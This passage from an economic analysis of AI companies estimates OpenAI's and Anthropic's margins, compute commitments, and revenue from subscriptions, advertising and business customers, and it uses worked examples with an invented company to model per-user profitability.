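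The weakest step is choosing which research to count, because GPT-5 drew on work done for earlier reasoning models and its successors drew on work done for GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and also tried a longer window. Through February 2026, GPT-5 and its two updates had made about $4 billion of gross profit, against more than $7 billion of research spending. The researchers thought the three models together might break even after three more months. That looks optimistic, since the models had lately been earning about $2 billion a quarter.

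### The reply from growth

Sevilla and colleagues don't regard this loss as alarming. Like the LessWrong essay, they argue that the company is growing and that its research is for a much larger business than it has today. Uber lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, and OpenAI's revenue was tripling annually when they wrote.

A simple test of this reply is to compare each year's research spending with the next year's gross profit. OpenAI's gross profit of $5.57 billion in 2025 covered 71 per cent of the $7.81 billion it spent on research in 2024, but only 29 per cent of its research spending in 2025. Growth therefore explains much of the gap, but not all of it. To cover 2025's research spending at the same 43 per cent gross margin, OpenAI would need about $45 billion of revenue in 2026. Four quarters like the third would bring in $40 billion, and OpenAI presumably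 earned less in the first two because it is still growing.

The reply works much better for Anthropic. Its gross profit in the first half of 2026 was about $14 billion, more than three times its computing bill for research and serving combined in the first nine months of 2025. In both cases the argument depends on continued growth.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, gave results to the end of June. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results. The annual figures in these filings are audited, but the 2026 figures are not.

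*AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. As late as the last quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. The quarterly figures for 2026 below combine these reports with the totals in *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies.

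| 2026 | Revenue | All computing | Computing per dollar of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.73 billion | $3.39 billion | $0.72 | −$1.67 billion |
| Second quarter | $11.56 billion | $5.56 billion | $0.48 | +$0.97 billion |
| Third quarter | $16.96 billion | $9.86 billion | $0.58 | −$0.57 billion |

Sacra warns that this ratio is not a gross margin, because it includes computing for research. It does set an upper limit on what computing for users cost. In the second quarter that was at most 48 cents per dollar of revenue, which left at least 52 cents before smaller costs such as customer support. In the third quarter at least 42 cents remained. Some heavy subscribers may well have cost more than they paid, but Anthropic as a whole was not losing money on its answers in 2026. For early 2025, when computing cost $2.51 per dollar of revenue, the limit is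 too high to show whether Anthropic was losing money on them.

*Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) explains that Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so its near-term costs are largely fixed. In the second quarter its revenue rose 144 per cent and its computing costs only 64 per cent. Fuller use of chips, better prices or a smaller share of computing for research would each lower the ratio of computing costs to revenue. The prospectus doesn't separate these causes, so the fall to 48 cents does not mean that an answer became five times cheaper to produce.

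In the third quarter the ratio moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its computing bill by $4.3 billion, or 80 cents of extra computing for each extra dollar of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as attributing the loss to $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than its multi-year deals, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The quarterly loss is therefore weak evidence of trouble with the margin on answers, and the computing ratio is better evidence.

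Company-wide profit measures differ just as widely. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out pay in shares and the donation charge, fell from 19 to 15 per cent between the two quarters. She also notes that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, or 3.5 per cent of the quarter's sales. The net loss for the nine months was $104 billion. About $94 billion of that arose because Anthropic's valuation went up, which made the shares it had promised to certain lenders worth more. That part of the loss used no cash, and operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same period.

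### What the 85 per cent margin leaves out

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* popularized a much higher figure. Kahn's figures for the first half of 2026 give the same gross margin of 85 per cent, with revenue of $16.28 billion and cost of revenue of $2.4 billion.

Anthropic's total computing bill for those six months was about $8.9 billion, so at least $6.5 billion of computing lies outside the 85 per cent. Most of this is presumably research and training. Counting all of it as a cost of serving would bring the margin down to 45 per cent. The true serving margin for the half-year, counting free users, lies somewhere between 45 and 85 per cent, and probably nearer the top if research takes most of the remaining computing. (Kahn puts research computing alone at $9.7 billion, which can't be right if all computing came to $8.9 billion. The larger number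 may be the whole research budget, salaries included.)

Anthropic's 85 per cent margin may be overstated, partly because of how it accounts for free users. If it books the computing they use as marketing, moving that expense to cost of revenue would lower the margin by about six points for each $1 billion. The margin may also leave out payments to cloud companies. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that more than 40 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that it does not disclose what it pays each of them. If, for illustration, they keep a fifth of those sales and Anthropic counts this as a selling expense, moving it to cost of revenue would lower the margin by another eight points.

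Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) had used data on Anthropic's computing to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44 per cent. That is much closer to the 52 per cent of revenue left after all computing costs than to the 85 per cent figure. PitchBook may have counted research computing as a cost of serving, which is an easy mistake when a company publishes only a total.

Strauss and O'Reilly list the figures that outsiders would need for a better estimate and that Anthropic does not report: how many tokens it processed for customers, its revenue and cost per token, and how much of its contracted capacity is in use. They contrast this with the oil industry, where American regulators require producers to report volumes, average prices and the average cost of producing a barrel. Without token counts, outsiders cannot check an estimate based on chip prices and speeds against Anthropic's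 accounts the way DeepSeek's figures allow.

Comparisons over time will also get harder. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It is now leasing more equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases through the chip company Broadcom, and Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat these leases more like investments. Suppose a company pays $100 million a year for five years. If it is buying a service, its operating costs are $100 million a year. If it is leasing, accountants might treat $400 million as equipment and $100 million as interest. Operating costs would then include $80 million a year for the equipment, while the interest would appear below the operating result. Operating profit would be $20 million a year higher, although the company pays the same cash.

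### Bills for computing not yet used

Much of Anthropic's future spending is already under contract as compute commitments, which are promises to pay for computing capacity in later years, often whether or not the company uses it. These commitments are not yet expenses, so they don't reduce today's margin. Published totals of Anthropic's commitments range from $441 billion to $895 billion, mainly because they count different contracts.

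| Total | Reported by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $441 billion | Tully | The 70 per cent of seven large contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Purchases of cloud computing |
| $630 billion | Tully | The same seven contracts in full, including equipment leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing plus deals to lease chips |
| About $800 billion | Parekh | All the partners named in the October prospectus |
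| $895.4 billion | Rijo | All purchase commitments and leases in the November amendment |

Several of these figures are consistent with each other. Adding the $161 billion of Broadcom leases to Kahn's $475 billion gives $636 billion, almost exactly Tully's total for the seven contracts, and 70 per cent of $630 billion is $441 billion. The November total is the broadest because it includes short-term commitments, leases that have not started and deals signed after September. Part of the increase comes from a Google contract that grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in a week. Another figure in circulation, $518 billion, is about 70 per cent of $740 billion, so it may be the non-cancellable part of the wider total that Kahn rounds to $750 billion, though this is a guess from the arithmetic.

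The payment dates matter more than the total for judging financial pressure. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045. Payments average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and December 2030. They then fall to about $30 billion a year unless Anthropic signs more contracts, which it surely will if it keeps growing.

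In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $39 billion a year on computing and earning $68 billion a year in revenue. If its computing bill rose to $116 billion a year, it would need about $200 billion of annual revenue to keep spending at the third quarter's 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly concludes that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks the company can pay easily if its growth continues but could struggle if demand for its coding tools is close to saturation. At the end of September, signed customer contracts guaranteed Anthropic $13.8 billion of future revenue, a fifth of what it owed for computing over the next twelve months. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so the danger is not immediate.

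Fixed bills can strain a company's finances even while its sales rise. Wren, the invented company, earns $300,000 a month and spends $150,000 on serving. Suppose it expects revenue to triple within a year and commits to buying $450,000 of chips a month. If it needs more, it has to buy them at short notice for twice the price.

| Monthly revenue a year later | Chips under contract | Extra chips | Gross margin |
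|---|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | $450,000 | none | 0% |
| $600,000 | $450,000 | none | 25% |
| $900,000 | $450,000 | none | 50% |
| $1,200,000 | $450,000 | $300,000 | 37.5% |

If revenue doubles instead of tripling, Wren makes $150,000 of gross profit, the same as before, and has nothing extra to pay for its growing research. If revenue grows by only half, the gross profit disappears. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this with an airline that has to pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. The last row shows that underestimating demand also hurts the margin, and Anthropic's third quarter looks more like that case than like a shortage of customers.

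The two mistakes call for different responses. A company that is short of chips saves money by making answers cheaper, because every token it avoids is one it would have bought at the short-notice price. A company with idle chips saves almost nothing that way, because it has to pay for the chips anyway. It gains by finding more paid use for them, through lower prices, more advertising or a product that people use more. It can also use the spare capacity for research, which reduces the pressure to find paid use, although research brings in no immediate revenue. Large commitments combined with slowing sales would therefore be a reason to look for efforts to raise use, and a shortage would be a reason to look for cheaper models and tighter limits.

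### Google and Meta

None of these methods works for Google or Meta, whose accounts do not separate their assistants from much larger businesses. Google's parent, Alphabet, reports results for its consumer services, its cloud business and its smaller ventures. Meta reports results for its family of apps and its virtual-reality division. Neither breakdown gives revenue, cost of revenue or computing costs for Gemini or Meta AI, so an outsider cannot calculate either assistant's gross margin or even set an upper limit on its serving cost.

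Gemini's costs are especially hard to separate from those of Google's other businesses. The Gemini app, which passed a billion monthly users in August 2026 according to Sacra, runs on chips and data centres that Google also uses for search and rents to other companies, including Anthropic. An extra Gemini answer might use capacity that would otherwise stand idle, or capacity that Google could have rented out. Google can also afford to run Gemini at a loss for years if doing so protects the search business, and the loss would barely reduce its total profit. For both companies, the hardware method gives a rough cost for an answer, but there is no published bill to check it against.

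## Estimating revenue from subscriptions, advertising and business customers

A company's incentives are hard to infer from its total revenue, because how much it gains from more use depends on the kind of customer. Subscribers pay a flat fee however much they use the assistant, advertisers pay only if people use it, and most businesses pay by the token. OpenAI and Anthropic publish only part of their revenue breakdown by customer type, so outsiders have to estimate the rest from customer counts and prices.

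### Subscriptions

Subscription revenue for a month is the number of payers times the average price. Over a year or more, cancellations matter just as much. Suppose 5 per cent of Wren's 10,000 subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays 20 months and pays $400 in all. If 10 per cent cancel, that falls to 10 months and $200. If Wren signs up 800 people a month, its subscriber count grows from 10,000 towards 16,000 at the lower rate and shrinks towards 8,000 at the higher one.

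In February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and about 50 million consumer subscribers. *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, by the programmer Simon Willison, puts the paying share at 5.6 per cent. Weekly users had risen to 1.2 billion by November, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, but the most recent subscriber count is from February. If the paying share has held steady, ChatGPT now has about 67 million subscribers. If all the new users are on the free plan, the share has dropped to 4.2 per cent.

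At $20 a month, 50 million subscribers would bring in $12 billion a year. The usual mistake is to assume that everyone pays this best-known price. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month in the United States and has local prices elsewhere. If half the subscribers had Go at the American price, the total would be $8.4 billion. OpenAI's Pro plans cost $100, $200 or $500 a month. If one subscriber in fifty paid $200 instead of $20, annual revenue would rise by $2.2 billion.

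OpenAI's total revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 offers a rough check. Fifty million subscribers at $20 a month would account for $3 billion, and the 9 million business users it had in February would add about $0.7 billion at $25 a month each. That leaves $2 billion for the API, large contracts and everything else. Sacra reports that businesses provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue. If that was already true in the first quarter, consumer subscribers paid less than $19 a month on average, which is plausible if many of them chose the cheaper Go plan.

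OpenAI has not published its cancellation rate, so any long-range forecast of its subscription revenue depends on a guess at that rate. Willison estimates that paying for $1 trillion of data centres would take one to two billion subscribers, each paying $10 to $20 a month for four years. For subscribers to stay four years on average, only about 2 per cent could cancel each month, which would be hard to achieve in a market where the best model changes every few months.

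### What a $200 plan can buy

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis bought every subscription plan that OpenAI and Anthropic sold. Its staff ran long coding tasks on each plan until they hit the weekly limit, and then worked out what the tokens would have cost through the API. Until then, the rule of thumb was that a $200 plan allowed about $2,000 of use, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*. CodeSOTA reproduces the results:

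| Plan | Monthly price | Most use in a month, at API prices | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 20 |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 20 |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 40 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 35 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 35 |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 70 |

The $14,000 in the last row is calculated at list prices, which include OpenAI's profit. If OpenAI halved its API prices, the figure would drop to $7,000, although the chips would have done the same work. The $13,800 difference between $14,000 and the $200 subscription price is therefore not OpenAI's loss on each subscriber, though people often read it that way. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* encourages that reading by presenting the experiment straight after a remark about the rising cost of serving subscribers. The difference isn't lost revenue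 either, since hardly anyone who pays $200 would pay $14,000 instead.

The API value of a coding task also depends on how much of the input is stored from earlier steps. For its GPT-6.1 Sol model, OpenAI charges $2 per million new input tokens, $0.10 per million stored ones and $10 per million output tokens. A task with 10 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens therefore costs $30 if all the input is new and $11 if all of it is stored. Coding agents constantly reread their earlier work, so pricing all their input as new greatly overstates what a plan is worth.

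Few subscribers come near the limit. GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's leading models in June, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At ten new input tokens for each output token, the $14,000 monthly limit on OpenAI's $200 plan pays for 175 million output tokens, or about 130 million words. A subscriber could not use that many by typing questions, and would need enough work to keep coding agents busy for much of the week. Willison, who calls himself a power user, put his own use at about $1,000 a month with each company, which is one-eighth of the limit on Anthropic's top plan and one-fourteenth of the limit on OpenAI's.

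CodeSOTA tried to infer average use from the companies' reported margins, and its results imply that subscribers use 20 to 35 per cent of what their plans allow. The estimate is weak because it leaves out the cost of free users, which also lowers the overall margin, and so overstates how much subscribers use. It also assumes that everyone has Anthropic's $200 plan, which understates use by Anthropic's subscribers because its cheaper plans allow less use per dollar.

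A $200 subscriber adds $200 to a revenue estimate however much they use the assistant. The experiment shows how much the cost of serving subscribers can vary while the revenue stays fixed. Both companies change their limits often, so the results apply to early June 2026 and may not hold for later months.

### Advertising

Advertising revenue is the number of ad views (impressions) multiplied by the price per thousand impressions, divided by a thousand. Wren's 100,000 free users ask 5 million questions a month. If one answer in ten carried an ad, and advertisers paid $20 per thousand impressions, Wren would earn $10,000 a month, or $1.20 a year per free user. Many advertisers pay per click instead. If people clicked on 1 per cent of the ads and each click cost $2, Wren would earn the same $10,000 a month.

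A quicker method is to multiply the number of users by the yearly revenue per user. It needs less information, but the result depends heavily on which company the revenue-per-user figure comes from.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT's ads had reached a $1 billion run rate less than 200 days after launch. In early December, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the rate had been $2 billion before the holiday season and rose to $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

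The $3 billion figure is a poor basis for a forecast because Friar may have annualised sales from Cyber Monday alone, one of the busiest shopping days of the year. If so, it reflects about $8.2 million of ad sales that day, $2.7 million more than the daily average at a $2 billion run rate. The $2 billion figure is a better guide to the normal pace, although it is also a run rate. If the run rate grew steadily from zero in mid-February to $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion by late November, OpenAI will take in $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion from ads in 2026, about 2.5 per cent of the $35 billion of revenue it has projected for the year.

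Spread over a billion weekly users, $2 billion a year is $2 each, or about $1.70 over November's 1.2 billion. For 2025, Meta reported roughly $196 billion in advertising revenue and 3.58 billion people using at least one of its apps each day, or about $55 per daily user. Google earned about $225 billion that year from ads on search and related services. It doesn't publish a comparable user count, but even spread over five billion people, that would be $45 each.

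Some of the gap comes from the way the companies count users. Fewer people use ChatGPT every day than every week, so revenue per daily user would be higher than $1.70, though still far below $55. Much more of the gap comes from how few ads ChatGPT users see. At the invented price of $20 per thousand, $1.70 a year pays for about 85 ads, or fewer than two a week. Someone scrolling through Instagram can see two in a minute. ChatGPT shows an ad only when a product is relevant to the conversation. Sacra adds that OpenAI keeps ads away from topics such as health and politics, and doesn't show them to users it believes are under 18.

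Advertising revenue per user also depends on location. In the last quarter of 2023, Facebook earned about $68 per monthly user in the United States and Canada, and less than $6 in the Asia-Pacific region. OpenAI started with American advertisers and had opened sales to advertisers in 63 countries by 24 September, according to *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026). EconoTimes puts the number at 89 by August, perhaps because it counts the countries where users see ads. On either count, many of the newest countries probably bring in less per user than the United States.

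The ads also have to work for advertisers. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that several agencies complained of poor results only days before OpenAI's August announcement. Google and Meta have had two decades to learn which ads people respond to, and businesses already plan their advertising budgets around those two companies.

Another company's revenue per user is a poor guide to what ChatGPT can earn from ads, though it is tempting to use. At Meta's $55 per user, ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would bring in $66 billion a year, more than OpenAI's entire run rate. Reaching that figure would require ChatGPT to carry many more ads or sell each one for far more. OpenAI does have room to increase ad revenue without getting people to use ChatGPT more. Sacra notes that OpenAI has signed up two advertising firms to fill unsold space.

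### Business customers

Revenue from businesses is the number of tokens they buy times the price they actually pay, plus any fixed fees. Wren's API customers use 20 billion tokens a month, which would bring in $100,000 at the list price of $5 per million. If one customer buys half of those tokens at a negotiated 30 per cent discount, Wren's revenue falls to $85,000. If a cloud company also resells half of that by value and keeps 16 per cent of its sales, Wren receives $78,200. An outsider who multiplied tokens by the list price would overestimate Wren's revenue by more than a quarter.

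Discounts can be large. OpenAI offered California's state and local agencies 50 per cent off usage and waived the monthly fee per user, according to EconoTimes. Kahn reports that Anthropic gives lower token prices to customers who commit to spending a minimum amount over several years.

*Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), citing Reuters' reading of a confidential draft of the prospectus, reports that Amazon and Google resold $2.16 billion of Anthropic's services in 2025, 47 per cent of its revenue, and kept about $351 million, or 16 per cent of those sales. Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue and the resellers' share as a marketing expense. With a share of 16 per cent rather than the fifth assumed earlier, moving it into cost of revenue would lower Anthropic's gross margin by about six and a half points instead of eight.

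OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made through partners such as Microsoft, so the same $100 sale could appear as $100 in Anthropic's revenue and $84 in OpenAI's. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's, but not by enough to change the overall comparison. If the 2025 proportions still held, counting sales OpenAI's way would have reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $16.96 billion to about $15.7 billion.

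Anthropic's prospectus also shows how much of its revenue comes from large accounts. The averages and the smaller customers' revenue below follow from the totals Sacra reports.

| Anthropic's customers, year to 30 September 2026 | Number | Revenue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid $100,000 or more | over 11,900 | $26.1 billion | $2.2 million |
| Paid less | about 40 million | $9.2 billion | $230 |

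Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of roughly $1.7 billion each. In 2025 two customers each provided 12 per cent, but in 2026 none has exceeded 10 per cent, so Anthropic depends less on any single buyer than it did. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 per cent of the nine-month total, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Stricter enforcement would put that revenue at risk.

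Counts of large customers are easy to misread because they use different periods. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that the number of customers spending more than $1 million a year rose from 500 in February to over 1,000 by early April. That count annualizes recent spending, while the prospectus counts what customers paid over twelve months. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a consultant who described a client that accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month. If the story is true, that client would count as a $6 billion customer on a run-rate basis, though it presumably did not intend to keep spending at that rate.

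Most of this revenue comes without a long-term commitment from customers. Usage-based sales made up 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. The $13.8 billion under contract at the end of September was less than Anthropic's revenue for the previous three months. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, told Morningstar that the revenue "looks repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

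Analysts disagree about how secure revenue from business customers is. In mid-2026, after talking to large companies about their AI budgets, SemiAnalysis estimated that the top tenth of customers provide most API revenue and were very unlikely to cut their spending that year. An executive quoted by Axios called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic's revenue grew 47 per cent in the third quarter despite price cuts, which supports SemiAnalysis's estimate for that period. But customers can switch fairly easily. Sacra cites the legal software company Spellbook, which moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

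### Forecasts and OpenAI's stall

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of the quarter. That is consistent with the quarterly revenue, because a run rate that climbs from $30 billion to $50 billion over three months averages $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter.

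Another quarter of such growth would have taken the run rate to $75 billion by the end of the year, but it was still about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly 20 per cent below what the company had expected, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The report relied on anonymous sources, and two flat months don't prove that growth has ended, but they do show that an extrapolation can fail quickly.

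In *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) reports that sources blamed the flattening on the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model and said that customers had not increased their spending. Landymore writes that OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding its income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of usage-based sales. That projection can change within weeks. A business that tries a new model heavily in September raises the projection for a whole year, even if it goes back to a competitor in October.

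A 20 per cent shortfall implies a target of about $62.5 billion, so OpenAI had expected to add $12.5 billion in two months. A good way to test such a target is to work out how many customers it would require.

| Source of an extra $12.5 billion a year | Needed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers at $20 a month | 52 million more | ChatGPT had about 50 million in February |
| Advertising | $12.5 billion more | The run rate before the holidays was $2 billion |
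| Businesses paying $2.2 million a year | 5,700 more | Anthropic has over 11,900 large customers |

Neither subscriptions nor advertising could have grown that fast. The target was realistic only if businesses kept increasing their spending very quickly. OpenAI had some reason to expect this, since it told Forlini that its business run rate had doubled in the third quarter. But growth like that often comes from existing customers giving agents more work, and they can stop adding work at any time. The customers Anthropic had a year ago now spend about nine times as much. If its whole customer base increased spending ninefold again, Anthropic's yearly revenue would pass $300 billion, so this growth has to slow sharply at some point.

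Price cuts make the revenue target harder to reach. OpenAI launched its small model GPT-5.6 Luna at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The later GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50 for the same amounts. A customer who switches must use 10 to 12 times as many tokens for OpenAI to earn the same revenue. A realistic forecast therefore needs separate assumptions about prices and volume, and about whether there will be enough chips to serve the extra volume.

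Annual revenue can keep rising long after sales stop growing. If OpenAI's annualised run rate stays at $50 billion through December, the company will take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and $34.9 billion for the year, almost exactly the $35 billion it projected. If the run rate then stays at $50 billion throughout 2027, revenue that year will be 43 per cent higher than in 2026, even though sales will not have grown since September 2026.

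## Working out the margin on each kind of user

A company-wide margin averages over users who earn the company a lot and users who cost it money. At the illustrative cost of $1.85 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs about a tenth of a cent, and an answer with 5,000 reasoning tokens costs about one cent. A user who gets ten short answers a day therefore costs about $3.40 a year, and one who gets ten reasoning answers a day costs about $37.

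The free user in the table below brings in $1.70 a year from ads, roughly what ChatGPT earned per weekly user before the 2026 holiday season. Both subscribers pay $20 a month, and the business pays Wren's list price of $5 per million tokens. The last two columns are for chips that are 90 and 10 per cent busy, instead of 30.

| User | Answers a day | Revenue a year | Cost a year | Margin | Margin at a third of the cost | Margin at three times the cost |
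|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, with ads | 10 short | $1.70 | $3.40 | −$1.70 | $0.60 | −$8.40 |
| Light subscriber | 10 short | $240 | $3.40 | $237 | $239 | $230 |
| Heavy subscriber | 100 reasoning | $240 | $372 | −$132 | $116 | −$875 |
| Business | 1,000 reasoning | $10,040 | $3,720 | $6,320 | $8,800 | −$1,120 |

Only the light subscriber is profitable in every column. The company would lose money on that subscriber only if tokens cost more than $130 per million, about 70 times the starting figure. The heavy subscriber's $20 a month covers about 65 reasoning answers a day at the starting cost, 196 at the lower cost and 22 at the higher one. The business customer is profitable whenever the price of a token exceeds its cost, and the number of tokens it buys affects only the size of the profit or loss.

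The kind of answer a user gets can affect the margin more than the cost of a token does. If the free user got ten reasoning answers a day, the loss would be about $35 a year instead of $1.70. OpenAI spent roughly $4 billion on free users in 2025, which is $4.70 each if there were 850 million, and somewhat more if there were fewer for most of the year. So the $3.40 estimate is at least the right order of magnitude, and free users were probably getting mostly short answers.

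Hardly anyone types 65 questions a day, but a coding agent can easily use as many tokens as those questions would. SemiAnalysis found in June that Anthropic's $20 plan allowed up to $400 of use a month at API prices. The estimates of what Claude Opus 4.8 costs to serve range from 10 to 28 per cent of its list price. If that share holds for input tokens too, a subscriber who used the whole allowance would cost Anthropic about $40 to $110 a month, a loss of $20 to $90.

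Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, describes a subscriber to one of Anthropic's more expensive plans who ran up about $1,800 at API prices in two days, after a configuration mistake routed the usage to a metered account. At the same 10 to 28 per cent of the API price, that usage would have cost roughly $180 to $500 to serve. Gomes calls the $1,800 an upper limit on what the company stood to lose.

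Gomes compares these plans to insurance with a maximum payout. Everyone pays the same premium, most people claim little, and the company keeps a reserve for months when many people claim a lot. Using the table's figures, the profit on one light subscriber covers the loss on 1.8 heavy ones, so the plan loses money only if more than about 64 per cent of subscribers are heavy. If the heavy subscribers use agents up to the limit, it takes between one and five light subscribers to cover the loss on each.

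### When one more message pays

A profitable user is not necessarily one whom the company wants to use the assistant more. That depends on the effect of one extra message, meaning a question and its answer. For a month in which a user sends *q* messages,

margin = F × s(q) + (a + p − c) × q

F is the fee and s(q) is the chance that someone who sends *q* messages stays and pays it. Each message brings in *a* from advertising and *p* from usage charges, and costs *c* to serve. One more message adds to profit when

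F × s′(q) + a + p > c

where s′(q) is the amount by which the extra message raises the chance of staying.

All the terms refer to an additional message rather than the average one, so *c* depends on how busy the chips are and how long the conversation already is.

The effect on staying, s′(q), is the hardest term to measure. Heavy users may cancel less often than light ones simply because the assistant is useful in their work. A company would need an experiment to learn whether prodding light users to send more messages would keep them too. An outsider who sees only that heavy users stay longer will overestimate the reward for increasing use.

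### A flat fee

With a flat fee and no ads, extra use earns money only by making the customer more likely to renew. Suppose the chance of renewing depends on use, q, through the invented curve s(q) = 0.95 − 0.2e^(−q/50), which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The subscriber pays $20 a month and asks for reasoning answers.

| Messages a month | Chance of renewing | Extra fee expected from the last 50 messages | Cost of the last 50 messages |
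|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | – | – |
| 50 | 87.6% | $2.53 | $0.51 |
| 100 | 92.3% | $0.93 | $0.51 |
| 150 | 94.0% | $0.34 | $0.51 |

Extra use stops adding to profit at about 103 messages a month, or three or four a day, if we count only the next month's fee. But if 5 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, one who stays will pay about $400 in all, and using $400 instead of F raises the limit to about 250 messages a month, or eight a day. The exact limits depend on the invented curve, but there is always a limit, because cost keeps growing with use while the chance of renewing can't exceed 100 per cent.

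A flat fee therefore rewards the company for making its assistant a small, regular habit. The company makes money when it brings back someone who has almost stopped using the product, but loses money when it keeps a heavy user online for another hour.

Companies limit that loss with quotas. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a survey of AI pricing, found that 16 of the 29 AI-native products whose pricing it could observe had a subscription with a usage quota. A provider can also reduce use by making the service less pleasant. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models a provider whose user pays nothing extra for each attempt, so only the wait discourages the user from trying again. If the user is unlikely to cancel, the provider can gain by slowing its answers until the user gives up on the task.

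The size of this temptation follows from Mahmood's equations. A user who keeps trying until the task succeeds costs the provider, on average, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If the expected loss from cancellations is smaller than that, the provider does better when the user gives up after the first failure. For a one-cent answer that works half the time, the threshold is two cents, so with a subscriber worth $400, giving up would have to cause fewer than one cancellation in 20,000. For an agent that costs $1 an attempt, with the same success rate and subscriber value, it would have to cause fewer than one in 200. Deliberate slowness therefore makes little sense for ordinary chat but could be profitable for expensive agent work, at least where there is no quota. Mahmood's model assumes that users know how the provider behaves, and it accounts for rival providers only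 through the assumed cost of losing a user.

### Advertising

Serving more messages to a free user who will never subscribe makes money only if *a* exceeds *c*. At $20 per thousand views, one ad brings in 2 cents. That pays for 21 short answers but fewer than two reasoning answers, so a company that relies on ads has a strong reason to keep free answers short and cheap.

The free user in the first table brings in less than 0.05 cents per answer, about half the cost. At that rate, the company would lose more if the user chatted more. It could break even by showing twice as many ads, or by getting the same ad revenue from five answers a day. Once an answer earns more than it costs, though, profit rises with every message, and the user's thousandth message of the month earns as much as the first. Of the ways to make money from people who use an assistant at home, advertising is the most likely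 to reward time spent for its own sake.

Too many ads drive people away. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides, for each question from a free user, whether to include an ad. In the model, an ad earns money at once but makes the user less likely to return and eventually subscribe. The company does best by showing an ad only when its immediate revenue exceeds the long-run value of an ad-free answer. For example, if an ad earns 2 cents and leaving it out raises the chance of a $400 subscription by one in 10,000, the ad-free answer is worth 4 cents, so the company should leave the ad out.

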